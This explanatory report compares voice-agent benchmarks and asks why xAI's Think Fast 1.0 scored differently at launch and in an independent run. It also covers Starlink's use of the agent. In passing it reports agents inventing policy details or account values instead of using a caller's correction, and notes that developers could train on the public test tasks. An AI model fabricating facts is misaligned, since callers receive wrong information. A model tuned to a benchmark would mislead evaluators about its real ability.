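Two annotators labelled the first critical error in each of 91 failed calls. Of these, 43 were on tasks that text models could do but most voice agents failed even with clean audio. The other 48 were on tasks that most voice agents could do with clean audio but failed in realistic conditions. The annotators agreed on 76 of the 91 calls and settled the rest by discussion.

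| First critical error | Clean group (43 calls) | Realistic group (48 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: faulty reasoning or action | 13 | 16 |
| Agent: misheard the caller | 10 | 16 |
| Agent: made something up | 6 | 6 |
| Agent: didn't respond | 1 | 4 |
| Agent: ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated caller: faulty reasoning | 9 | 1 |
| Simulated caller: hung up too early | 0 | 4 |

Authentication, the step at which the agent identifies the caller, was the main bottleneck in both groups. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when the caller spelled them out. The agent can't do the rest of the task until it finds the account, so one misheard letter can make the whole call fail.

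An agent can often fail this step even if it rarely mishears a character. "Mei", "Patel" and the zip code 76165 contain 13 characters. If an agent hears each one correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 13 right in 77% of calls (0.98¹³). At 95% per character, that falls to 51%. A human clerk who misses a letter usually asks again or tries a likelier spelling. Some agents in the study did neither, and others went silent after several failed attempts.

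Agents made more errors of reasoning or action than of mishearing, such as changing the wrong item or forgetting the second half of a request. Some of these errors also occurred during authentication, when an agent failed to ask for a spelling. Reasoning before acting might prevent many of them, but it may help less when the model did not hear a letter.

The proportions apply only to these two groups. Ray and colleagues selected tasks that text models or other voice agents could complete. This makes sense for studying the effects of speech, but it leaves out tasks that are hard whether the agent uses text or speech.

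### What the simulation leaves out

The test is only in English, so a good score doesn't show how well an agent would handle a call in Spanish or Japanese. Other benchmarks have begun to cover more languages. Bogavelli (2026) announced one such extension in December in *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual*.

The simulated callers are easier to deal with than most people. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the callers are more patient than real users and remember everything except the facts a script tells them to forget. They also can't mishear the agent, because they read its words as text. Annotators found the agents' speech intelligible in all 91 calls, so this shortcut probably had little effect on the results in early 2026. But the benchmark doesn't score how pleasant an agent's voice is.

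In other respects the simulation can be too harsh. The simulated caller made the first critical error in 14 of the 91 failed calls, or 15%, and the agent lost the point anyway. Some of the tasks that τ-voice inherited were also faulty. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page for the text version, warns that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. When Sierra released τ-voice, it added corrections from outside users, which should have reduced the problem.

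The tasks and the scoring program are public, so anyone can check a result, but developers can also practise on the test. Sierra withholds the official voices for this reason, though developers can still train a model on the 278 problems. Such a model might do better on the benchmark than with a real company's customers.

### Does thinking time cost a model anything?

The task score depends on the final state of the database, so it doesn't directly penalize a model for taking time to think. A model that takes four seconds to answer gets the same credit as one that takes half a second if both leave the database in the same state. A delay can lower the score only if it changes the course of the call, and short delays rarely do.

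The simulated caller stays quiet through a pause of two or three seconds but speaks again after about five seconds of silence, as Mei Patel did twice. Its instructions are to ask whether the agent is still there, and to hang up in frustration if the agent stays silent after two such questions.

The time limit is also generous, at 1,200 seconds according to the paper's list of settings or 10 minutes according to its error analysis. In the jigsaw call the agent spoke 15 times, so two extra seconds of thinking each time would have lengthened the call from three minutes to three and a half. Annotators labeled only 5 of the 91 failures as timeouts, and they used that label for agents that talked too much as well as for slow ones.

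Some of an agent's thinking may not count on the simulated clock. Each tick adds 200 milliseconds to the call, however long the computers take to process it. The simulation pauses while GPT-4.1 writes the caller's next line, a method that *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), a later benchmark, borrows from τ-voice. The agent's servers keep running during the pause, so a model that reasons in the background could use the extra time. The advantage is probably small, since the caller's side took no more than about 1.5 seconds in 95% of cases. Ray and colleagues also tried artificial delays of five seconds and saw no adverse effect on the agents, but they were looking for harm, not an unfair benefit.

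*DuplexWorld* (2026), which builds on Sierra's released software, claims that in its own version a model's latency never shifts an event in the timeline, and that slow and fast models produce comparable recordings. In the original τ-voice results, at least some of the delay did affect the timeline. The average time to begin a reply in Clean calls ranged from 1.05 seconds for xAI to 1.69 seconds for OpenAI. Ray and colleagues count this time in their latency measure, which they report separately from pass@1.

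Tools take no time in the simulation, which Ray and colleagues list as one of their simplifications. In *DuplexWorld*'s version, tool results arrive on the next tick. An agent that makes ten unnecessary lookups therefore keeps its caller waiting no longer than one that makes two. Tests on live connections can capture such waits. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured delays of 4.25 seconds for the fastest system and 10.12 seconds for a chained one.

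A high τ-voice score therefore supports only part of xAI's claim about Think Fast 1.0. Sierra attributes the model's jump on the leaderboard to explicit reasoning, and the score is reasonable evidence that the model used its tools more reliably than its predecessor. But the score doesn't show that the reasoning added no delay, because a model that paused for three seconds to reason before every reply could have scored just as well.

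Newer voice models make it harder to pause a test between exchanges. GPT-Live, for example, expects a continuous stream of audio, and OpenAI warns in its testing guide that a test can't pause that way. In τ-Voice 2.0, Artificial Analysis runs GPT-Live with a simulated caller that generates its lines in real time. This version uses 50 tasks in each domain, replaces GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.5 as the caller and allows calls of up to 2,400 seconds. If the caller contradicts its script, Artificial Analysis discards the call and runs it again, up to three times. Scores from τ-Voice 2.0 are not comparable with those from the earlier version.

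## Why did it score 67% on the launch chart and 52% in an independent run?

On the first version of τ-voice, Think Fast 1.0 completed 67.3% of the tasks according to xAI's launch chart, and 52.1% when Artificial Analysis ran the same 278 tasks in May 2026. It came first both times. Neither company explains the 15-point gap in its announcements, and it is too large to be due to chance. OpenAI's models did as well in the independent run as on xAI's chart, or slightly better, so the run wasn't simply harder for every model.

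### The launch scores

xAI's chart compared the model with its predecessor and with one rival each from Google and OpenAI. The news site Claw Times gives the totals, along with Think Fast 1.0's score in each line of business. Some news reports also printed such scores for the rivals, but those don't average to the published totals. The table therefore takes the predecessor's and OpenAI's from Sierra's paper and leaves Google's blank.

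| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecoms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Fast 1.0 | 62.3% | 66% | 73.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | – | – | – | 43.8% |
| Grok Voice Fast 1.0 | 39% | 36% | 40% | 38.3% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 45% | 40% | 21% | 35.3% |

The total is the plain average of the three domain scores, which for Think Fast 1.0 is (62.3 + 66 + 73.7) ÷ 3 = 67.3. The model beat its predecessor by 23 points in retail, 30 in airlines and 34 in telecoms. OpenAI's model came last overall because of its telecoms score, though it beat xAI's older model in the other two domains.

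The last two rows are results from Realistic calls, and both models had scored much higher in Clean ones. xAI doesn't seem to have inflated its new model's lead by comparing a clean score with its rivals' noisy ones. Sierra plots Think Fast 1.0's 67% on the same timeline as the predecessor's 38% and calls the difference a 29-point jump.

Sierra also lists the score on its own leaderboard, so xAI isn't the only source for it. Sierra says it has worked with every major provider of voice models, but neither company says whether xAI or Sierra ran the calls.

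The model appears to have had one attempt at each task, because the scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks passed: 71 of 114 in retail, 33 of 50 in airline and 84 of 114 in telecoms. If the scores were averages over three attempts, all three would correspond to whole numbers only about once in 27 times.

### The independent run

BestHub's summary of the May results, *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*, reports that the calls included varied accents, background noise and simulated packet loss. Think Fast 1.0's calls averaged 5.6 minutes.

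| Model | Launch chart | Artificial Analysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Fast 1.0 | 67.3% | 52.1% | −15.2 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | – | 39.8% | – |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 35.3% | 38.8% | +3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (High) | 43.8% | 37.7% | −6.1 |

xAI's model led its nearest rival by 23.5 points on the launch chart and by 12.3 points in the May run. The nearest rival in May was GPT-Realtime-2, which wasn't on the launch chart. The lead over GPT-Realtime-1.5, which was in both runs, fell from 32 points to 13.3.

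Sierra used the 67% score when it wrote that voice agents now retained about 79% of what the best text models could do (67 ÷ 85). With the independent run's 52.1%, that share drops to 61%. The lower score also puts Think Fast 1.0 just below GPT-4.1's 54% in text, which it had passed with 67%.

### How much could chance explain?

A model that completes 60% of tasks on average won't complete exactly 60% every time. If *p* is its true success rate and *n* the number of tasks, the typical random error, called the standard error, is

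√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 278) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points.

About 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so within about 6 points here. The difference between two runs has a wider margin because both runs contain error. If each run made one attempt per task, that margin is √(5.8² + 5.8²), or about 8 points.

The 15.2-point gap is nearly twice that margin. If the two runs had been equivalent, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a thousand pairs of runs. The true margin is probably narrower, since both runs used the same tasks, and a task that is easy in one run tends to be easy in the other. Artificial Analysis also averages the three newest trials where it has them, which reduces the error in its score.

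Publishing only the best of several runs would not fully explain the 15-point gap either, because the best of five typically beats the average of the five by only about 3.4 points. There is no sign that anyone picked a result this way.

Only Think Fast 1.0 has a score that clearly differs between the runs. The changes for the other two models are small enough to be chance. The calculation assumes that calls fail independently, but a wrong setting or a faulty connection can spoil many calls at once, and the margin of error doesn't account for that.

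### What differed between the two tests

The two tests were very similar. Artificial Analysis used Sierra's 278 tasks, divided them into the same domains and checked the final database in the same way.

| Feature | Sierra's leaderboard | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated caller | GPT-4.1, reading the agent's transcript | The same |
| Caller's voices | Official voices, which Sierra withholds | Its own, made from adapted versions of Sierra's public descriptions |
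| Audio | Realistic, with published noise levels | Accents, noise and lost audio, levels not given |
| Agent's instructions | Include advice to ask for spellings | Support role, tools and policy; no spelling advice mentioned |
| Think Fast 1.0's reasoning setting | Not given | Not given |
| Attempts per task | Apparently one | Three where available |

Whatever lowered xAI's score in the independent run had much less effect on OpenAI's models, so the test was not simply harder for everyone. OpenAI's August 2025 model scored 30% on Sierra's timeline and 30.4% in Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of its leaderboard. GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored slightly higher in the independent run.

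A different set of caller voices could have lowered Think Fast 1.0's score more than its rivals' scores. In Sierra's retail experiment, accented voices hurt xAI's December model more than its rivals, and Think Fast 1.0 may have inherited some of that weakness. But nobody has published the same experiment for Think Fast 1.0, and both runs had accented callers. Two voices made from nearly the same description would have to differ a great deal to lower a model's score by 15 points. Artificial Analysis also lists Sierra's two plain American voices without saying how often it used them. Using them more often would probably have made the calls easier, so it wouldn't explain the lower score.

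Different reasoning settings can produce gaps of roughly this size. In Artificial Analysis' tests, GPT-Realtime-2 scores 30.8% with minimal reasoning and 39.8% with high reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live goes from 26.2% to 37.7%. Think Fast 1.0 reasons by default, and its high score on Big Bench Audio suggests that Artificial Analysis left reasoning on for that test. xAI's chart doesn't give Gemini's reasoning setting, and a difference in settings could easily account for Gemini's six-point gap.

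The agent's instructions could also affect the score. Sierra told every model to ask callers to spell names and email addresses letter by letter, and to ask again if it couldn't find the account. Many calls fail at that step. An agent without these instructions might do worse, though it isn't obvious why that would lower xAI's score and not OpenAI's. xAI's silence setting could matter too, but neither company has published its value.

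A different averaging method would not explain the gap, and neither would training on the public tasks. Artificial Analysis may have counted all tasks equally instead of averaging the domains, but that would have changed the launch score only from 67.3% to 67.6%. If xAI had trained the model on the public tasks, the model would have had that advantage in both runs, because the tasks were the same.

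Sierra publishes the full calls behind each voice entry on its leaderboard. Comparing them with Artificial Analysis' calls, task by task, could show whether the extra failures began with a misheard name, an interruption or a wrong decision later on. For now, the voices, the instructions or the settings could each explain the gap, and the published records give no strong reason to prefer one explanation.

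Artificial Analysis's 52.1% is the better figure for comparing Think Fast 1.0 with later models, because Artificial Analysis has no competing model and also tested the successors.

### Scores for versions 2.0 and 3.0

xAI itself switched to the independent figures three months later. Its announcement of version 2.0 credits Artificial Analysis with a score of 56.5% for the new model, 52.1% for Think Fast 1.0, 45.7% for GPT-Realtime-2.1 and 37.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. xAI doesn't mention the 67.3% there. A customer who set the April chart beside the July one would conclude that the new version was 11 points worse than the old.

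Elon Musk announced on 29 July that Grok Voice was now first in "agentic performance" (Basenor, *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0*, 2026). Think Fast 1.0 had already been first in May. Version 2.0 scored 4.4 points higher, but the margin of error on the comparison is close to 5 points, even with three attempts per task for both versions. On this test alone, version 2.0 may have been no better at finishing tasks than Think Fast 1.0.

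Version 3.0 made a much bigger advance. It scored 71.6%, about level with GPT-Live-1 but with 40% less delay, according to 杨亮 (2026), in *SpaceXAI 发布 Grok Voice 3.0*, a Chinese news report on the October launch. In November, Artificial Analysis' table had version 3.0 in third place:

| Model | τ-voice score |
|---|---|
| Phonic 1 (High) | 79.9% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 74.5% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% |
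| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 68.6% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | 59.3% |

Astra and Sol are the OpenAI models that do GPT-Live's background work. Version 3.0 and the Astra entry are about level, since the 2.9-point gap between them is within the margin of error.

The 71.6% score can be compared with the earlier 56.5% only if both came from the same version of the test. At some point Artificial Analysis adopted τ-Voice 2.0, whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. The charts on the November leaderboard are labelled τ-Voice 2.0, and so is the task score in the combined ranking, according to Artificial Analysis' *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, the Japanese edition of its methodology.

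The scores in the November table fit the old test better than the new one. GPT-Realtime-2 still has 39.8% and GPT-Realtime-1.5 still has 38.8%, as in May. Phonic's 79.9% also doesn't match the new test's 450 calls (150 tasks with three attempts at each), because 359 successes give 79.8% and 360 give 80.0%. The number of calls could be slightly different, though, if Artificial Analysis dropped some.

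SpaceXSI's launch table gives version 2.0 an overall score of 81.3 on Artificial Analysis' combined index, which is the average of four results. Given the other three, the τ-voice result must be about 56%, which is version 2.0's old score from July. Artificial Analysis probably used the same test for version 3.0, because it ranks the two versions against each other.

If the 71.6% score comes from the old test, version 3.0 scored 15 points higher than version 2.0 and nearly 20 points higher than Think Fast 1.0, far beyond the margin of error. If it comes from the new test, the size of the improvement is unknown, and the comparison with GPT-Live-1 is less even than it looks. On τ-Voice 2.0, OpenAI's voice model gets extra instructions to pass reasoning and tool calls to its background model, while the other models get only the shared prompt.

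## How well does it do on tests that xAI did not cite?

Since the launch, researchers have tested Think Fast 1.0 on at least four benchmarks besides τ-voice, and it completed more tasks than any other speech-to-speech model on each. On the broadest of the four, though, its whole lead over OpenAI came from guiding a pedestrian through a city, and the two companies' models tied at 48% on ordinary customer-service calls.

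### Five phone lines and a walk across town

That benchmark is *DuplexWorld*, which Aryan Bhosale and colleagues at the company Centific and the University of Maryland published in August 2026. They wrote 135 scenarios for five phone lines, in banking, insurance, travel, healthcare and logistics. The callers ring because self-service has already turned them away. The agent's instructions leave out the institution's rulebook, so the agent has to recognise when it needs to look up a rule. Each line has nine kinds of conversation, including ones where the caller makes a single request, changes a fact halfway through or asks for something the agent must refuse.

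The sixth "world", Pathfinding, has nine scored scenarios, for a total of 144. The agent guides a pedestrian by voice across a grid of 64 junctions. It has the map and a GPS position accurate to about 40 metres, but no tool for finding which way the pedestrian is facing. The pedestrian won't use compass directions, so the agent has to work out "turn left" or "keep going" from what the pedestrian reports while they keep walking.

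Bhosale and colleagues tested five commercial speech-to-speech systems, running every scenario five times on each over simulated phone lines with noise and lost audio. They scored 3,825 conversations, or 387 hours of speech, including extra Pathfinding runs on clean audio. They identify xAI's system as Think Fast 1.0, but it appears in their logs only as "xai-realtime", which doesn't by itself establish which version answered. They ran its Pathfinding calls on 1–3 August, just after version 2.0 had become xAI's recommended model.

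To pass, an agent must leave the records in the right state and, in some scenarios, make particular tool calls or tell the caller particular things. On the phone lines, agents left the records in the right state about 25 percentage points more often than they passed, partly because doing nothing also leaves the records right when the agent should refuse a request. In Pathfinding, the pedestrian must be at the destination when the call ends, after walking at most a third further than necessary.

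| System | All six worlds (95% interval) | Five phone lines | Pathfinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Fast 1.0 | 49.0% (about 45–53%) | 48.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 43.3% (39.8–46.8%) | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 39.8% (35.9–43.7%) | 37.9% | 48.9% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini | 18.8% (16.0–21.6%) | 20.7% | 8.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Sonic | 1.1% (about 0–2%) | 1.3% | 0% |

The figures are pass@1, and the overall score is the plain average of the six worlds. The two approximate intervals combine each system's margin on the phone lines with the sampling error in Pathfinding.

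Bhosale and colleagues treat a difference as unresolved when the intervals overlap. By that rule, Think Fast 1.0 was better than Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, but its lead over GPT-Realtime-2.1 is unresolved. Nearly all of that lead comes from Pathfinding, one of the six worlds, where a 33-point advantage adds 5.6 points to Think Fast's average.

Pathfinding shows a real difference in ability, even if few companies need directions read to a pedestrian. OpenAI's model often lost track of which way the pedestrian was facing. Under its guidance, the pedestrian made 43% of moves without a confident instruction, compared with 23% under Think Fast 1.0. Across all five systems, most pedestrians who never arrived ran out of time. When the map didn't show that streets were closed, xAI's model failed too, in 13 of 15 attempts. The Pathfinding scores come from only 45 conversations per system.

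On the phone lines, Think Fast 1.0 led in three worlds and GPT-Realtime-2.1 in two, mostly by margins too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-Realtime-2.1's clearest win was in travel, where it completed 67.4% of the calls, the highest score of any system in any world. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 93% of the travel scenarios, against 65% for Think Fast 1.0, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The right response in travel is usually to correct the caller's mistake or stick to a refusal, without changing anything. Both models made more tool calls than necessary in 76% of these conversations, so excess lookups don't explain the difference.

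Think Fast 1.0 did best relative to its rivals when callers changed their minds. It completed 67% of the calls in which the caller revised something after the agent had started acting on it, while GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 44% and Gemini 47%. xAI's launch demonstration, in which a caller corrects an address, therefore showed one of the model's relative strengths. Think Fast 1.0 scored 45% on requests that the agent should refuse, compared with 57% for GPT-Realtime-2.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

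xAI's text model Grok 4.3 judged whether the agents had told callers what they needed to know, which counted in 88 of the 135 phone scenarios. There is no sign that this favoured xAI's agent, since Grok 4.3 passed it 68% of the time on this measure and OpenAI's agent 74% of the time.

### Chained systems and other languages

*EVA-Bench* (2026), published by the business software company ServiceNow, is the only one of the four benchmarks that ranks Think Fast 1.0 alongside chained systems, and two of those systems ranked higher. It has 213 scenarios from three areas of business. Its accuracy score covers more than the final state of the records. ServiceNow's introduction, *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)*, points out that an agent can complete the task and still invent a detail of the company's policy.

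On 23 July 2026, Think Fast 1.0 ranked third for accuracy on ServiceNow's rankings page, *NOWAI Bench*, scoring 59% (interval 54–64%). The top system, which scored 67% (62–72%), was a chain that used OpenAI's text model GPT-5.4 between a separate transcriber and synthesiser. Another chain built around GPT-5.4 scored 60%. Neither chain's lead over Think Fast 1.0 is statistically clear, but xAI's speech-to-speech design showed no accuracy advantage over the older chained design.

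xAI advertises more than 25 languages, and Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Multilingual*, tested six of them: English, Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin. They adapted 150 τ-voice tasks to each language, with native speakers reviewing the callers' names, voices and manners of speech. Think Fast 1.0 completed the most tasks in every language. It averaged 75.1%, well ahead of GPT-Realtime-2's 55.7% at its highest reasoning setting.

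Its scores in the six languages were within 8.7 points of one another, the narrowest range of any system tested. The other models' scores dropped much more in Korean, often because they put the family name where the database expected the given name and couldn't find the account. Think Fast 1.0 had only one attempt at each task, and Ray and colleagues left it out of their significance tests, but a 19-point lead over 900 calls is far too large to be luck. The 75.1% can't be compared with the earlier τ-voice scores of 67% and 52%, because those tests used a different simulated caller and a different selection of tasks.

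### Succeeding every time

Two very different agents can both have a pass@1 of 70%. Suppose a company receives 1,000 address changes and 1,000 refund requests. Agent A completes 70% of each, while agent B completes every address change but only 40% of the refunds. The company can give agent B all the address changes and leave the refunds to its staff. If it uses agent A, somebody has to check every call, because any of them could go wrong.

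Pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task in all of *k* attempts, shows this difference. Agent A's pass^3 is 0.7³, or 34%. Agent B's is 100% on address changes and 0.4³, or 6.4%, on refunds, for an average of 53%.

*DuplexWorld* estimates pass^3 from five runs of each scenario. Five runs contain ten possible combinations of three. If an agent passed four of the five runs, four of those combinations contain only successes, so the scenario counts as 0.4. An agent that passed three runs gets 0.1.

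Requiring three successes roughly halved the leaders' scores. Think Fast 1.0 fell from 49% to about 26%, GPT-Realtime-2.1 from 43% to 21%, and Gemini from 40% to 17%. Think Fast 1.0 still had the highest score, but it succeeded in all five runs on only about 15% of the scenarios.

A business that gets the same request thousands of times needs the agent to succeed on nearly every call, because each customer typically expects to call only once. An agent with an 80% success rate would still fail on 2,000 of every 10,000 calls. Calling again may help, since Think Fast 1.0 passed at least one of three runs on 69% of the scenarios, but in a real system the first attempt may already have cancelled the wrong order.

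Bhosale and colleagues conclude that failures concentrate on particular scenarios. If every scenario had been equally hard, a model with a pass@1 of 49% would have had a pass^3 of 0.49³, or 12%, less than half of Think Fast 1.0's actual score. A company could therefore test its most common requests many times to find the ones the agent handles reliably.

Repeated runs under the same conditions may still make an agent look more reliable than it is. Ray and Barres (2026) ran GPT-Realtime-2 three times on each of 200 tasks in *τ-Elicitation*, a benchmark from September. It passed all three runs on 51.5% of the tasks under ordinary conditions, but on 38.5% when they replaced two of the runs with a noisy call and a call full of interruptions.

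### Names, numbers and email addresses

According to Doolpa, xAI said at launch that the model could take down names, addresses and numbers accurately even from callers with strong accents or hesitant speech.

*DuplexWorld* measured how accurately the systems recognized credentials, the details that callers give to prove who they are. It used the word error rate, which is the number of words the system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. Think Fast 1.0 had a rate of 14.4%, against 10.4% for GPT-Realtime-2.1, 15.5% for Gemini and 20.2% for OpenAI's smaller model. GPT-Realtime-2.1 probably recognized credentials better than Think Fast 1.0, but their intervals just overlap (8.2–12.6% and 12.4–16.4%), so the rule that Bhosale and colleagues use would leave the difference unresolved.

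Word error rate understates how much harm an error can do. One wrong digit in an eight-digit account number is an error rate of 12.5%, but it makes the lookup fail. A better measure is whether the agent notices the mistake and ends up with the right number.

Ray and Barres built their benchmark to test that. The agent phones a customer whose record is missing information, asks for the information and saves it. The 200 tasks cover ten kinds of value. The simulated customer is very cooperative, spelling accurately when asked and correcting any mistake the agent reads back. A text model passed every task. The voice agents had to save the exact value, and they were tested on each task in an ordinary call, a noisy call and a call full of interruptions.

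| Model | First attempt at the value wrong | Checked errors that ended up right | Right in all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Fast 1.0 | 42% | 24% | 41% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, highest reasoning | 69% | 27% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 65% | 37% | 13.5% |

Think Fast 1.0 did significantly better overall than every other system. It misheard less often on the first attempt, and it almost always asked for a spelling or read the value back, whether or not it had heard correctly. The other systems checked only about two thirds of their errors. Think Fast 1.0 was also the only model that checked more when the line was noisy. Its success rate varied less between callers' voices, with a gap of 15 points between its best and worst voice, compared with 27 or 28 for its rivals.

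But checking usually didn't lead to a correct value. Out of 100 values, Think Fast 1.0 got 42 wrong at first. It put about 39 of those through the checking routine that xAI advertises and corrected 9 or 10, which left more than 30 wrong. Ray and Barres observed that agents often repeated the mistake or made up a different value instead of using the caller's correction.

This result is consistent with OpenAI's better word error rate in *DuplexWorld*, because that test used a newer OpenAI model and counted single words. *τ-Elicitation* counts whole values, and Ray and Barres deliberately made half of them hard, such as rare names and long codes.

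A company can improve the results with stricter instructions. When Ray and Barres told the agents exactly when to ask for a spelling, read back, correct and confirm, Think Fast 1.0's success in all three conditions rose from 41% to 54%. This added 21 to 28 seconds to a call, depending on the model. In calls that collected two or three values, the share of fully correct calls rose from 64% to 82%, averaged over the models, when the software validated each value immediately and asked for a retry.

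Accuracy also depends on the kind of value. Without the strict script, the three models in the table above together got 60% of dates and 47% of phone numbers right in all three conditions, but only 10% of street addresses, 8% of email addresses and 2% of medicine names. Dates and phone numbers have a fixed format, which gives a model some help when it misses a sound, while email addresses have almost no fixed format. Think Fast 1.0 enters data more accurately than the models it was compared with here, but a company that needs exact email addresses would still need another check.

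### Smooth conversation and finished work

*DuplexWorld* found that neither how a voice agent sounds nor how well it takes turns predicted whether it would do its job. A manager who tries out several agents will probably notice those two qualities first.

Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic was better than any other system at ignoring coughs and remarks meant for somebody else, and its turn-taking was respectable, but it completed only about one task in a hundred. An agent that seldom acts has few chances to respond to the wrong thing. Gemini scored worst on turn-taking because it went quiet while calling tools, but it completed far more tasks.

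Bhosale and colleagues checked the pattern across all five systems and all five phone lines. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the results the same way, −1 when the rankings are opposite and 0 when they are unrelated. Task completion had a correlation of −0.06 with turn-taking and −0.04 with one automatic estimate of sound quality. OpenAI's two models had the best sound by other estimates, but the larger one completed 2.3 times as many tasks as the smaller.

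One measure of the conversation, "conversation progression", did correlate with completed tasks, at 0.83. It scores whether an agent avoids repeated questions, lost information and pointless tool calls, and Think Fast 1.0 had the best average on it. A manager running a trial would learn more from counting how often the agent repeats a question than from judging its voice.

In *τ-Multilingual*, Think Fast 1.0 completed the most tasks but had the lowest combined score for natural language and clear speech. About 20% of its utterances contained an error that a listener would notice, compared with 6–9% for the other systems. Across all the systems, the most common of these errors was reading punctuation or formatting aloud. Think Fast 1.0 also talked for more than 45 seconds without a break in 34% of its calls.

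Its calls also averaged 24.7 minutes, compared with 11.7 to 14.2 minutes for the OpenAI and Google configurations. Some of the extra time may have gone into finishing tasks that the others gave up on, but a real customer could well have hung up. Slow replies can't account for most of the difference, because Think Fast 1.0's average turn-taking delay was only 1.20 seconds.

### The callers are simulated

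In all four benchmarks, a computer program plays the caller. In *DuplexWorld*, *τ-Elicitation* and *τ-Multilingual*, the caller speaks with an ElevenLabs voice, as in τ-voice. These three also build on Sierra's software, and Sierra staff helped write the last two. Good results on all three are therefore weaker evidence than good results on unrelated tests, because a model that suits the simulator could benefit every time. ServiceNow developed *EVA-Bench* separately, so it is a useful check.

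The choice of simulated caller can affect the score more than the choice of agent. Bhosale and colleagues tested GPT-Realtime-2.1 on the same 45 calls with three different language models writing the caller's lines. The agent completed 27% of the calls with one of Google's models as the caller, 38% with the OpenAI model used in the main test and 58% with one of Anthropic's. That 31-point range is over five times Think Fast 1.0's overall lead.

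A seemingly minor audio setting can also ruin a result. At the default voice-detection threshold of 0.5, some simulated voices were too quiet to trigger the agent, and in 67 of 128 trial calls it greeted the caller and then fell silent. Bhosale and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.2 before the scored runs, and the problem largely disappeared. The same problem could conceivably have contributed to the gap between Think Fast 1.0's two τ-voice scores, since Artificial Analysis used its own voices, but nobody has shown that it did.

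Human reviewers checked failed calls in Sierra's two newer benchmarks for mistakes by the simulated caller. They blamed the caller for 2 of 90 failures in *τ-Elicitation* and 5 of 104 in *τ-Multilingual*, far fewer than the 14 of 91 in the original τ-voice study. The low scores are therefore mostly due to the agents' mistakes.

But even a simulated caller that makes no mistakes can be too easy to serve. In both of these benchmarks, as in τ-voice, the caller reads the agent's words as text, so it can't mishear them. This probably helps Think Fast 1.0 more than its rivals, because its speech contained the most errors in both benchmarks. A real caller who mishears a confirmation code can't use it, even if the database record is correct.

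*Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviewed the research published up to October and found 21 benchmarks that test whether voice agents achieve a practical result. Only five use human speech. One of these, by Lin and colleagues, uses recordings of 12 people, but its "Grok" entry is the service from December 2025, not Think Fast 1.0.

*Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (Artificial Analysis, August 2026) describes a comparison in which paid human callers talked to two unnamed agents and chose the one they preferred. Their favourite was Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal reasoning setting, although it completed only 74.6% of their tasks. Grok Voice 2.0 completed the most, 94.7%. As in the simulations, people's favourite agent needn't be the most effective, and Grok's strength is finishing the task, but this Grok result is for the successor to Think Fast 1.0.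 *Joi-Bench-Task*, published in November, tests only the even newer version 3.0.

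## What do the Starlink figures show?

Starlink's callers are real customers, unlike the callers in the benchmarks. According to xAI, Grok Voice was answering about 20,000 of their calls a day by October 2026. It resolved roughly 70% without staff, and a quarter of its sales calls ended in an order. These figures are good evidence that the agent does useful work on a large scale, but much weaker evidence of how many callers got the help they needed, because xAI hasn't published what it counts as resolved or how Starlink's own staff did on similar calls.

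### One agent for sales and support

A single agent with 28 tools answers both sales and support calls on 1-888-GO-STARLINK. On a sales call, it looks up the caller's address, helps them choose between a home plan and a travel plan, and takes the order through to payment, according to xAI's *How Starlink handles 20,000 calls a day on Grok Voice* (2026), a case study dated 19 August. On a support call, it deals with billing, deliveries and faults. If equipment has failed, the agent runs diagnostics, checks which replacements are available, confirms the address on file and ships the part. It can also grant service credits, which reduce the customer's bill.

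Starlink had already given a text chatbot many of these powers. *Progress 2025*, Starlink's review of its year, describes a Grok chatbot that could run diagnostics, order replacements and issue credits. It could also see each customer's payments, orders, past contacts and technical readings from their equipment. The phone agent probably uses many of the same tools and data. If so, part of its success is due to software Starlink built before Think Fast 1.0 came out. xAI also developed the model in close collaboration with Starlink, so another company might get worse results from it.

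### Starlink's support before the phone agent

Starlink began without phone support. In March 2021, Starlink Services (2021), a SpaceX subsidiary, told Pennsylvania's utility regulator that customers of its trial service could complain through an online portal or by email. It promised to add phone support before connecting customers under a federal rural broadband programme.

SpaceX opened a hotline in 2024 for customers in the United States and Canada with connection problems. At first it ran only on weekdays, from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. Central Time, according to Tesla North's *Starlink Finally Launches 24/7 Live Phone Support* (2026), which draws on a PCMag report. By February 2026, it was open around the clock and also served Australia and New Zealand.

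Starlink first offered Grok to customers as a text chatbot. ISPreview's *Starlink Add Grok-powered AI Chatbot to Support Broadband Users on Website* (2026) reported in January that Starlink had added the chatbot to its website, a few months after adding it to the app. Grok began taking phone orders in early February, as Tesla North's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Now Taking Your Starlink Orders* (2026) describes, and by mid-April it was also answering support calls.

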